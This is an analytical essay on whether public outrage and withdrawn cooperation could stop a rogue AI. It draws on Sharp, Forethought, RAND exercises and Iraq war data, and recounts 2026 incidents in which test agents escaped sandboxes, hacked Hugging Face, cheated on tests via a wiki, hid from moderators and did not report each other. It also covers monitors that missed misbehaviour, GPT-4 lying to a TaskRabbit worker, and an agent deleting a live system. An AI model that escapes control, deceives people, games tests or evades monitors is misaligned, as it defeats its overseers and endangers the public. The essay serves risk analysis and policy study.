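In August 2026, after the Hugging Face investigation, Cotra described a scenario that draws on all three arguments. She fears that AI agents will set up a rogue deployment inside an AI company, meaning copies that run without the knowledge or control of the people responsible for them. The hidden agents would interfere with the systems meant to detect them and win over each new model the company produced. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to AI, and governments and armies would come to rely on its products. By the time anyone understood what had happened, the rogue agents might control systems that nobody could do without.

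She thinks agents will quite likely be able to take the first step within six months, unless security improves dramatically. She does not predict a takeover in that time.

Cotra also thinks the July incident may be the clearest warning people ever get about losing control of AI. The agents were capable enough to do something alarming, but they made almost no effort to hide it from humans. Later agents may understand people better and have more reason to keep quiet. They could also tamper with the records that investigators use. Cotra's team relied heavily on an AI to read the agents' transcripts, and she says they had no protection against it lying. If it had made suspicious errors, the team might have dismissed them as ordinary sloppiness.

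Several facts, most of them supplied by Cotra, make the incident less ominous. The agents barely thought about humans. When some of them gained control of a group of OpenAI's computers, they were so noisy that the company's security staff noticed and soon shut them down. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were operating under reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence about what they could do under normal ones. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and although Cotra suggests that a hidden group with that aim might evolve into one that mainly sought to preserve and enlarge itself, nobody has observed this.

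Cotra's scenario also requires the agents to stay hidden through many generations of models, and a single model that refused to join could expose them. Patel thinks AIs with independent origins might be more likely to report a conspiracy. Cotra doubts that openly available models could keep the leading ones in check, because they would be much less capable. She agrees that more time would give people more chances to notice, but thinks the agents might escape detection even if progress took twice as long.

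### Where the two sides part

Backlash against a rogue AI depends on four conditions: the AI needs people, people notice its harm and trace it to an AI, it commits visible atrocities, and its opponents can act in time. Optimists and sceptics disagree about whether these conditions would hold. titotal more or less assumes that people would know an AI was responsible, whereas Cotra does not. The players in Washington acted a few months too late.

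On an intermediate view, both sides may be right about different AIs, because the outcome depends on how capable the AI is when it first does visible harm, compared with the people and machines defending against it. People will probably defeat an AI that is still weak at that point, and may be better prepared for the next one. But if the AI can already survive everything they can do, their opposition will come too late.

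However, an AI can be more capable in some areas than in others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were expert hackers but took hardly any interest in how humans might respond. An AI with that mix of abilities could do great damage and still get caught.

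## Whether a rogue AI needs people's cooperation

Backlash weakens an armed group largely by cutting off the help it receives. Outrage could weaken a rogue AI in the same way only if the AI relied on people who knew what it was and could refuse to help it. In 2026 a rogue AI would certainly rely on people, but few of them would need to know what it was.

### Power that rests on obedience

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, studied how people without weapons defeat governments that have them. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, argues that rulers have no power of their own. They draw it from six sources:

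- authority, meaning that people accept their right to rule
- the number of people who obey and help them
- those people's skills and knowledge
- habits of obedience, or a shared faith or mission
- property, money, transport and communications
- the ability to punish

All six depend on cooperation. Even punishment does, because a ruler who wants to jail strikers needs police to arrest them, and the police can stall or mutiny. Sharp writes that if enough people refuse to help for long enough, the rulers become ordinary people.

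To achieve this, large numbers of people have to stop cooperating at the same time and keep it up when the ruler punishes them. They also need unions, churches, town councils or other bodies that can act independently, since a united government can deal with isolated objectors one by one. Sharp thinks the damage to a ruler grows with the number of people who disobey, the number of institutions that join them, and how much the ruler depends on them. For a rogue AI, the last factor matters most, because even mass refusal would not hurt an AI that didn't need people's cooperation.

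An AI hiding in a data centre would need much less cooperation from people than a government does. It would not have to persuade anyone of its right to rule, and it could get more workers and skills by running more copies of itself. Material resources would be the hardest of Sharp's six sources of power for it to replace, since it must have chips and electricity. If it later tried to govern people, it would need more help, because, as Sharp observes, rulers need more assistance when their control is more detailed.

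### Replacing the people who might refuse

Sharp assumed that the helpers would be human. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines what happens when the helpers are AI systems.

Even dictators currently need soldiers, officials and workers, and any of these may refuse an order they think is wrong. Established democracies rarely have military coups, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If a leader could replace all these people with AI systems that obeyed only him, he would no longer have to win anyone over. He could even dismiss the supporters who helped him gain power.

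A coup leader would not need to automate the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

The paper is mainly about human plotters, such as presidents, generals and the heads of AI companies, but its central point also applies to a rogue AI. Once machines replace soldiers, no soldier is left to refuse an order, whether it comes from a person or an AI. A rogue AI might take over the machines by hacking them, or corrupt them before anyone installed them. Forethought describes how a company's chief executive could tell one generation of AI to build a secret loyalty into the next, with each generation passing it on until an army bought the result. A rogue AI working inside the company could make later generations loyal to itself in the same way, which is close to what Cotra fears.

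Other parts of the argument apply less easily to a rogue AI. A president can lawfully order an army to buy robots, and a chief executive can demand to use a model without anyone watching. A rogue AI holds no such office, so it would have to deceive or persuade someone who does. An ambitious human might be the easiest to use. Forethought suggests that plotters could stage a coup with AI systems that only pretended to share their aims, and later lose power to those systems.

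The plotters in that case would know they were working with an AI but would be wrong about which of them was in charge.

The argument also depends on events that have not happened. In Forethought's scenario, robots can fully replace soldiers and manual workers, and governments choose to deploy them. Until then, a rogue AI needs people to put it in a position where it can do without them. Soldiers who object to being replaced therefore have far more influence before the robots arrive than after. Forethought also advises armies to buy their AI from several suppliers. This advice was meant to stop a human plotter, but it would also help against a rogue AI, because one rogue system would be less likely to command every robot.

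### What people supply

Militants and rogue AIs have some needs in common, but they get different people to meet them.

A guerrilla who needs shelter depends on a family that usually knows or suspects who he is and can turn him out if it dares. A rogue AI needs computers to run on. A company that rented it computers would probably believe it had an ordinary customer, and the owner of a hacked machine would not know the AI was there. Either could remove it within minutes of finding out.

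Militants get money from sympathisers, foreign states, crime and extortion. Sympathisers know what they are paying for and can stop, while victims of extortion also know but may be too afraid to stop. An AI could steal money, or earn it by doing remote work for clients who thought they had hired a person or an ordinary software service. Those clients could stop paying only if they learned the truth, and the AI could look for others.

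Militant groups need recruits, who know what they are joining and sometimes desert. A rogue AI can copy itself instead of recruiting. Its copies might disagree, but they would not have parents urging them to leave.

Guerrillas also rely on villagers to tell them where the army is and who has been talking to it. The villagers know whom they are helping and can refuse to talk. An AI could learn a great deal from the internet and from computers it had broken into. The people who wrote the messages and reports it read would not know they were helping it, and they could hardly stop writing them.

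The greatest difference is that an armed group depends every day on the silence of neighbours who could give it away, whereas nobody can inform on a rogue AI if nobody knows it is there.

A rogue AI's suppliers would be less likely than people living among guerrillas to know what they were dealing with, but if they did know, they might find it easier to act. In Kalyvas's account, people who inform on guerrillas may lose their families, whereas a cloud company that closes an account normally loses only a customer. A powerful AI could try to frighten its suppliers, but it would have to reveal itself to do so.

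An AI also has physical needs that it cannot meet by copying itself. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five things a rogue AI would depend on: data centres, networks, robots, production and electric power. It would need all five to operate worldwide, but it might survive in one place with only some of them. The table shows who supplies the main physical needs today.

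| Need | Who supplies it | Would they know? | Could they stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Cloud companies, AI developers, owners of hacked machines | Usually not | Yes, once they find the right account or machine |
| Electricity | Power companies and grid operators | They know the data centre but not who is using it | Yes, but they would cut off its other users too |
| Repair | Technicians and suppliers of spare parts | Usually not, since they work for the data centre's owner | Yes, though the machines would fail gradually |
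| New chips | Chip designers, factories and the firms that equip them | No | Yes, though existing chips could run for years |
| Other physical work | Contractors, couriers, owners of robots | Usually not | People could, but a hijacked robot could not refuse |

These losses would affect the AI at very different speeds. If the power company cut off a data centre, the centre's backup generators would run until they ran out of fuel. If the technicians walked out, most of the machines might keep working for months. A strike at the chip factories might not affect an AI that already had enough chips to finish its task.

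### A thousand copies by the hour

A rogue AI might need little willing help from people, judging by the cost of running an AI. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, tracks rental prices for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. In November 2026 its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gave a price of $2.82 an hour, less than half the $6.62 of late 2023.

What 1,000 copies would cost depends on how many chips each copy needs. The prices below are real, but the chip counts are only illustrations:

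- If each copy had one chip to itself, the total would be 1,000 × $2.82 = $2,820 an hour, or about $25 million a year.
- Many large models do not fit on one chip. If each copy had its own server with eight chips, the total would be $22,560 an hour, or about $198 million a year.
- Operators usually save money by running many copies on the same server. If each eight-chip server could handle 50 copies, 20 servers would be enough. Their 160 chips would cost about $451 an hour, or $4 million a year.

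In the first case, a copy would pay for itself by earning $2.82 an hour, which is very little for skilled work. An AI that could find clients might therefore support itself without donors. One that used somebody else's machines would not have to pay for computing. When OpenAI's agents took control of a group of the company's computers in July 2026, OpenAI was paying for those computers.

However, chips are not always available to those who can pay. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s, which customers can rent without a long contract, as sold out from February to April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that customers who already had such chips kept them even after prices rose. The market has since loosened, and in late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus. The AI might therefore now pay less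 than the sums above suggest, and sellers with unrented servers might ask a new customer fewer questions.

The $2,820 an hour depends on many people. The AI would need clients to pay it and a bank or payment company to handle the money. It would rent computing power from a large cloud company, a smaller firm that specialises in AI chips, or a marketplace that resells other companies' spare capacity. Whichever company it rents from needs technicians, a power company and Nvidia's suppliers. None of these people has to like the AI or even know that it exists, since it could look to them like a start-up that pays its bills.

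Any of these businesses could refuse to serve a rogue AI. But if one cloud company closed the AI's account, the AI could apply to another company under a different name. For refusal to work, the companies would have to know which customer was the AI and tell one another.

### What it would take to survive without people

An AI that killed or drove away its suppliers would have to do their work itself. Researchers at RAND examined the most extreme version of this problem in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

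Vermeer and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival, because people seemed too numerous, adaptable and spread out to wipe out. They then tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or climate change to kill everyone. They did not ask whether an AI would want to, or count the collapse of civilisation as success.

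The team found that some people would probably survive a nuclear war, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. It could not rule out extinction from engineered diseases or industrial gases. Engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone they reached, but the AI would still have to deal with communities that had isolated themselves. Industrial gases that trap much more heat than carbon dioxide could make the planet uninhabitable if an AI managed to have enough of them produced without anyone stopping it.

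The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed. It would have to

1. adopt extinction as a goal,
2. gain control of the physical systems that create the threat,
3. persuade people to help and hide its actions for long enough, and
4. keep going without people to support it.

Without all four abilities, the attempt would fail. Vermeer calls extinction very hard to bring about but not impossible, and thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. The Sociable, a technology news site, reported the conclusion that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present, but could cause considerable devastation if someone gave it that purpose, enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

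The third and fourth requirements are in tension because the AI needs people's help at first but must be able to do without it by the end. If it did visible harm while it still needed that help, the backlash could defeat it. Once it no longer needed help, people could still attack its machines, but they could not weaken it by refusing to cooperate.

A rogue AI could also do far less than cause extinction and still be dangerous. An AI whose only goal was to keep running, or to control a country, could leave most people alive and keep using their labour. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, made a related objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), arguing that an AI already in control could order people to do its work or give them a false reason for doing it. The AI could also take its time, because people would probably not regain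 control.

Sharp would reply that orders work only while people fear the punishment, and that rulers who rely on force need more than grudging compliance. This is a good answer if the AI needs millions of workers, but a much weaker one if it needs a few hundred, because the AI could watch them closely and a strike by everyone else wouldn't affect it.

### Whether robots would be enough

Some people who fear AI have imagined it ending its need for people by inventing microscopic machines that copy themselves. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online essay, argues that ordinary robots could also end that need. Humanoid robots would operate the machinery that people operate now, and robots would build more robots. The essay suggests that this might take about a year.

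According to the same essay, chip factories would be the hardest part to automate. The robot economy would have to grow to roughly the size of the whole world economy, and people would probably notice it and attack before it was complete. They could also cut off its electricity while it depended on the ordinary power grid. The essay's plan for doing without people therefore begins with the AI secretly taking over one country through human puppets.

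In September 2025, robots were nowhere near taking over all this work. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) counted millions of robots in use around the world, including self-driving cars, drones and household machines. But they described the market for humanoid robots as "still nascent" and thought many problems remained before general-purpose AI models for robots would be practical. Robotics may have moved quickly since then, as the rest of AI has. Even so, in 2026 people still build and repair the data centres, run the power stations and staff the chip factories.

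Cost is another obstacle, although it may not last. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, more than six times the rent of an H100 GPU, and that this would fall below $1 an hour after mass production. At that price, robots could be cheaper than human workers almost everywhere, if they could do the work.

Robots able to do damage are likely to arrive long before robots able to keep an AI running. A hijacked car can block a road or hit a crowd, but it can't replace an electrical transformer. Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots could need only a software update to serve a hostile AI, and that a rogue AI might exploit a flaw common to many of them. An AI that used them to attack too early would reveal itself while it still needed human technicians.

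They also point out that if robots take over repair work, too few trained people may be left to restore services after an attack. Having robots do repairs would also make the AI less dependent on people.

People can affect how fast this happens. Gruetzemacher draws on work by Vermeer and another RAND researcher, Chad Heitzenrater, on designing security that would force even a superintelligence to resort to methods that might fail or expose it, such as persuading people. For example, autonomous machines could require hardware-enforced authorisation, and people could keep physical switches that quickly shut down energy systems. An AI that couldn't hack its way past these would need a human accomplice, who might expose it.

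### Helpers who do not know

Outrage can quickly end willing cooperation, which is help from people who know whom they are helping and could refuse. Outrage alone does not end unwitting cooperation, because the people providing it do not know that they are serving a rogue AI. A technician horrified by news of an attack might still unknowingly repair the server running the AI that planned it.

A small job and a plausible excuse can be enough for an AI to get such help. In a test that OpenAI described in its 2023 report on GPT-4, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 falsely replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Human evaluators had set up the test and helped with some of the steps, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 could have managed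 a network of hired helpers.

People who learn that they are helping a rogue AI may not stop at once. A cloud company might know that one of its thousands of customers was a rogue AI without knowing which. A power company could identify the data centre the AI was using but find that it also stored a hospital's records. And some people would know whom they were serving but be too frightened to stop because the AI was blackmailing them. They would need protection before they could refuse, as the informers Kalyvas studied needed protection.

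None of the needs in the table requires willing cooperation today. But the AI is vulnerable because almost all of its helpers would have good reason to stop if they found out what they were helping. A cloud company has no loyalty to a customer it has never met, unlike a guerrilla's family, who may shelter him whatever he does.

### People who might side with an AI

Some people might keep helping a rogue AI even after learning the truth. It could find supporters among people who agreed with it, loved it or wanted its money, although optimists expect it to have no supporters.

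Some people already hold beliefs that could lead them to sympathise with a rogue AI. Richard Sutton, a prominent AI researcher, has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and should not resist it. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and lost his job. Neither man has proposed helping an AI to hurt anyone. But someone who believed that AIs should succeed humanity, or that shutting one down was like killing a person, might hesitate to report an escaped one.

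Attachment is probably more common. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested, some writing as if they had lost a friend, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. These users were objecting to a product decision, and GPT-4o was not in hiding, but they showed that people will campaign to keep a particular AI running. After an attack, devoted users might refuse to believe that their companion was responsible, much as Afghan villagers surveyed by Lyall, Blair and Imai were more forgiving of harm from the Taliban than from foreign troops.

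Profit is the simplest motive for cooperating with a rogue AI. Some hosting companies already make a business of renting servers to criminals and ignoring complaints. A few of them would presumably rent to an AI that could pay, at least until the police began investigating.

How much these people matter depends on how many the AI needs. Suppose a million people could each do some useful task for it, and outrage turned 99.9 percent of them against it. That would still leave 1,000 possible helpers. If the AI needed only ten, the backlash would have failed to deny it enough help. Sharp's kind of resistance works best against an opponent that needs the cooperation of a large part of the population.

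But the helpers would have to be in the right places. A thousand devoted users scattered around the world could open bank accounts and carry parcels, but they could not run a chip factory. Each helper would also add to the risk of exposure. If each had a 1 percent chance of informing on the AI in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63 percent with 100 helpers and about 10 percent with ten. The AI would do better if only a few of its many helpers knew the truth.

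### What would settle the question

Much of this dispute is about what machines can do, which people could test. The most useful test would be to see how long a data centre and its power supply could run without people entering or repairing anything. If robots could keep both going for years, technicians and power workers would have lost most of their ability to stop a rogue AI by refusing to work. A chip factory that ran without people would be stronger evidence that a rogue AI didn't need their cooperation, particularly if robots could also build the factory's equipment. An AI with only the data centre and power supply could survive for a while, but it would eventually run out of working chips.

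Researchers could test sooner whether an AI can support itself commercially. With permission from the companies involved, they could give an AI a false name and a little money, and see whether it could find clients, rent chips and pay its bills for several months without anyone noticing. Repeating the test with stricter identity checks would show whether suppliers could make it harder for an AI to use their services.

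It is harder to find out what helpers would do once they knew they were working for a rogue AI. Researchers could hire people for harmless tasks, tell some of them halfway through that their employer was an AI that had escaped its developer's control, and count how many of those carried on. But people who had seen a real attack on the news might behave very differently.

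## Whether the harm would be noticed and traced to an AI

Most of the people a rogue AI relied on would stop helping if they learned what it was. But somebody would first have to notice that something was wrong and then work out that an AI was responsible, and either step could fail. A bank might lose money for months without noticing, or notice on the first day and blame a clerk.

Attribution means establishing who or what caused a harm, well enough for others to act on it. It can be partial. An investigator might be sure that an AI carried out an attack without knowing which AI it was, whether a person was directing it, or where it was running. People would probably need to know all three to stop the AI.

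### Whom Iraqis punished

Some of the best evidence that blame matters comes from the Iraq war. In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro studied how the number of insurgent attacks changed after civilians died, using weekly data from all 104 Iraqi districts from February 2004 to February 2009. The data on deaths came from Iraq Body Count, a nonprofit that compiles press, hospital and morgue reports, and the data on attacks came from about 169,000 reports by the American-led Coalition.

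Condra and Shapiro tested whether attacks on the Coalition and the Iraqi government rose or fell in the week after one side killed more civilians than it had the week before. They looked at these changes because comparing violent districts with quiet ones would prove little, since heavy fighting produces both attacks and civilian deaths. Their method relies on luck in who gets hit. Whether a stray bullet kills someone depends largely on whether anyone happens to be in its path. The number of attacks in a district one week predicted the next week's number very well, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation was only 0.04 for the number of civilians the Coalition killed and 0.14 for the number insurgents killed.

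The change in insurgent attacks depended on who had killed the civilians. Each extra civilian the Coalition killed predicted 0.0027 more insurgent attacks per 100,000 residents, and each extra civilian the insurgents killed predicted about 0.017 fewer. In a district of 500,000 people, ten extra civilians killed by insurgents would mean about 0.8 fewer attacks the following week, and ten extra killed by the Coalition would mean about 0.14 more. These effects are small and, according to a 2010 draft of the paper by Condra and Shapiro, lasted less than four weeks.

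Condra and Shapiro think the effects arise because civilians punish insurgents by telling soldiers where they are, and punish the Coalition by withholding that information. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) tested this with declassified counts of tips to Coalition forces. Tips fell after government forces accidentally killed civilians and rose after insurgents did.

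Existing loyalties may also have mattered. The pattern was clearest in districts where no ethnic or religious group made up more than two-thirds of the population. In Sunni districts, where the insurgency was most popular, Condra and Shapiro found no reliable fall in attacks after insurgents killed civilians. But their estimate for those districts is so imprecise that the fall could have been as large as elsewhere.

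However, attacks on the Coalition also fell after the many killings that Iraq Body Count could not attribute to anyone, often because the bodies had been dumped by the road. Each extra death was followed by about 0.013 fewer attacks per 100,000 residents. Condra and Shapiro suggest that most of these killings were acts of intimidation, which either backfired on the insurgents or took up time they would have spent attacking soldiers. The neighbours may also have known who the killers were, even though the journalists did not.

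Nobody would have the kind of local knowledge about a rogue AI that can let a villager recognise a gunman's car or his cousin. The victims of a hacked water plant would have to wait for specialists to tell them what had happened. Publicity would therefore matter more than it does with human groups, though it has mattered even there. *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties* (Condra and Shapiro, 2014) reports that simply telling people their country suffered more violence than its neighbours could reduce support for violent organisations.

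### How long the 2026 incidents took to surface

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. They were trying to pass tests their developers had set rather than pursuing a grand aim of their own, but nobody had told them to attack outsiders. The incidents give some idea of how long people take to notice such attacks by AI agents.

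The dates below come from the companies' own statements, mainly Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the account OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | A Claude model broke into outside systems. Anthropic discovered this in August. |
| April | The earliest of three more incidents involving Claude models took place. Anthropic discovered all three on 24 July. |
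| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 4 July | Agents caused an outage inside OpenAI, which led the company to investigate. |
| 11–12 July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent it could not identify had attacked it. |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity, which it linked to Hugging Face the next day. |
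| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. |
| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed three incidents. |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had taken over wiki sites. |
| 9 September | Anthropic disclosed the incident from January. |

Hugging Face's security system, which uses AI to sort warnings, detected the intrusion within days, and the large number of automated actions made it clear that an AI was carrying out the attack. The company then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. Commercial AI models had blocked its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines.

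The victim still could not work out whose AI had attacked it. It suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or an open model that had none. Either explanation would naturally lead people to look for a human hacker. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents had actually come from its own tests.

The organisations that Claude attacked did worse. Anthropic reached two of the three before publishing its July report, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic searched for incidents only because of OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, but the review left out some relevant runs, including the one from January.

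OpenAI noticed several symptoms without understanding them. After the outage on 4 July, it removed the access that the agents had gained, rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests. The people running that response did not know about the agents' message board, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked Hugging Face until the company said it had been attacked. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, as many companies would prefer to do after a break-in, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect the attack to its agents.

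### The wiki that looked like spam

In the wiki incident, a moderator noticed the agents' activity early but had no reason to think it was important. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents began posting on DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming site, on 24 May, and the moderator removed the posts as spam on 2 June. The agents came back and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, mostly to help each other cheat on tests, and then stopped almost completely on 22 June.

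The public found out in September, when Raphael Satter of Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. OpenAI then acknowledged it. The company may have known for longer. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from internet addresses connected with OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. If the inference is right, OpenAI waited about two and a half months to tell the public.

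These delays are worrying partly because the agents were not trying hard to hide. Anthropic reported in September that Claude never attempted to conceal what it had done. Some of the wiki agents made backup copies of their pages when they saw a moderator deleting them, but they also used account names that mentioned OpenAI. An AI seriously trying to avoid attention would presumably take longer to find.

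On the other hand, hardly anyone was monitoring the agents. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but had not turned it on for these tests. It says the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

But this kind of monitoring has limits. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents, those that relied on written reasoning missed the case it considers most worrying. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Nolan also reports that in OpenAI's tests of its later Astra model, the written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

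The incidents are also a poor guide to how people would respond to deaths. A company may take months to discover that somebody has copied its database, but people notice within minutes when a city's traffic lights fail and cars start hitting pedestrians. If an AI caused physical harm on a large scale, the difficulty would more likely be tracing the harm to the AI than noticing it.

### Who had the records

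Hugging Face had a detailed record of what the agents did to its computers. Only OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and knew which tests were running at the time, so only OpenAI could say for certain where the attack came from.

The researchers who studied the wiki had the same problem. TechSpot lists their main clues: account names in OpenAI's style, traffic from Microsoft's cloud, requests from ChatGPT, and visits from addresses that OpenAI owned. This was a good circumstantial case, but according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, the researchers described it as an educated guess, which OpenAI later confirmed.

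A developer that holds the records can also decide who sees them. OpenAI brought in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, but it set the terms. METR and Redwood Research state that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their post except a description of those terms. According to Nolan, their review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups may hesitate to press the companies they investigate too hard because they depend on them for future access.

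American law did not require OpenAI to disclose either incident. The European Union's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident to regulators, and two days to report the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. A report to a regulator warns the public only if the regulator passes it on.

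People inside a company can get around these obstacles by talking to reporters. Unnamed OpenAI employees helped Reuters and said executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the wiki. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The employees are probably the closest parallel in the 2026 incidents to Shapiro's Iraqi informers, though they ran much smaller risks.

Well-behaved AIs may not expose a conspiracy among other AIs, although developers might be able to train future models to do so. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that investigators found only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Some agents refused to take part, but they did not report the others.

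If an AI had fully escaped, there might be no company whose records could show whether it caused the harm. The developer would have logs only up to the escape. Later evidence would be scattered among cloud companies and the owners of hacked machines, most of whom would not know they had it.

### Twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles

Officials may have to respond before they know who attacked them. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise simulated this situation. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 players acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and had to agree on advice for the president.

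In the first of two turns, the players learned that a cyberattack had struck self-driving cars, drones, robots, and the equipment that runs water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar reports were coming in from around the world. The players did not know who was responsible.

They soon found that the best response depended on who was responsible. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces quickly to deter China elsewhere, particularly around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks before the AI spread. They could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

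The players would take some measures that made sense whoever was to blame: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they also feared further attacks, and said uncertainty about these would push them towards more aggressive action. A wrong guess about China could therefore have been very dangerous.

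In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories, and nobody knew their goals.

Knowing that an AI was responsible was of limited help to the players. In every run they wanted to shut down infected machines but thought the government's ability to do so was poor. They did not know which systems were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Private companies owned most of the machines, and many robots came from abroad. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, since an AI might have taken over software switches. They also wanted a way to counterattack, and their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an AI that had spread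 this far might be nearly impossible to deal with.

Two of the groups discussed what ordinary people should do. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others objected that civilians might destroy equipment the country needed to recover. The groups did not settle this, so even a public that knew it was fighting an AI might not have received clear instructions.

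The exercise is good evidence of what officials would want to know, but much weaker evidence of what would happen. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts and only 17 were current or former officials. They had come to an exercise about advanced AI, so they were probably quicker to suspect an AI than real officials would be. Their pessimism about fighting the AI partly reflects the scenario, in which the AI had already spread everywhere. Most importantly for attribution, the organisers told the players who was responsible. Real investigators might take months to work that out, or reach the wrong answer.

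### Mistakes in both directions

Investigators might easily blame people for harm done by a rogue AI, because so many people now use AI to do harm. In August 2026 the Center for AI Safety cited a Reuters report of a surge in AI-powered cyberattacks and ransomware against companies. A rogue AI's attack could look much like one of these, and evidence that an AI carried it out would not show whether a criminal was directing the AI.

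If rogue AIs were behind very few of the attacks that involved AI, even a good test for them would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose investigators examine 1,000 such attacks, and a rogue AI was behind only one. Their test recognises a rogue AI 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags 5 percent of attacks by people. It would flag about 50 attacks by people and probably the real one as well, so the chance that any particular flagged attack came from a rogue AI is less than 2 percent. After 30 false alarms, investigators might not take the next alarm very seriously.

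Governments and rogue AIs could also exploit the confusion. A government caught attacking a power grid could claim that its AI had escaped, and a rogue AI could leave evidence that pointed to a government.

The opposite mistake is to blame a rogue AI for harm it did not cause. Suppose an email service, a bank and an air traffic control system all failed in the same week, soon after news that AI agents had broken into several companies. Many people would suspect a rogue AI, even if the failures were unrelated accidents.

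AI might still have contributed to such a failure. If an AI had found flaws in the bank's software, for example, engineers might have hurried to repair them and broken something in the process. AI would then be part of the cause, but there would be no attacker to fight.

An AI can also cause damage directly without being rogue in any meaningful sense. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division was fixing a routine bug and chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which took the system offline for 13 hours. If people called every such accident an AI rebellion, they would be less likely to believe a report of a real one. They might also switch off systems that hospitals or airlines needed, and then be reluctant to do so again.

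### Blaming the developer

When people do trace harm to an AI, many will blame the company that built it. The Center for AI Safety reported that after the July incidents, members of Congress wrote to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Economist asked whether AI developers should be "treated like the owners of dangerous animals". Under English and American common law, someone who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the harm it does, even if they were careful.

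Tracing the harm to the company behind a rogue AI would in some ways help people fight it. People can locate a company, and a court can order it to hand over its records or turn off its machines. The company also knows the model better than anyone else. If it had to pay for any harm its AI caused, it would have a strong reason to contain the AI better and monitor it.

But a company that expects to be punished also has a reason to keep quiet, at least if it thinks it can regain control of the AI before outsiders notice. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reports OpenAI's reasons for treating its two incidents differently. The company regarded the attack on Hugging Face as a security breach, for which it had an established procedure, and disclosed its role the day after discovering it. It regarded the wiki incident as another example of misalignment, meaning that a model had not followed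 human intentions, a problem on which it had already published research. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such incidents in future. A legal duty to report would be more reliable, especially if the penalty for hiding an incident were much larger than the penalty for having one.

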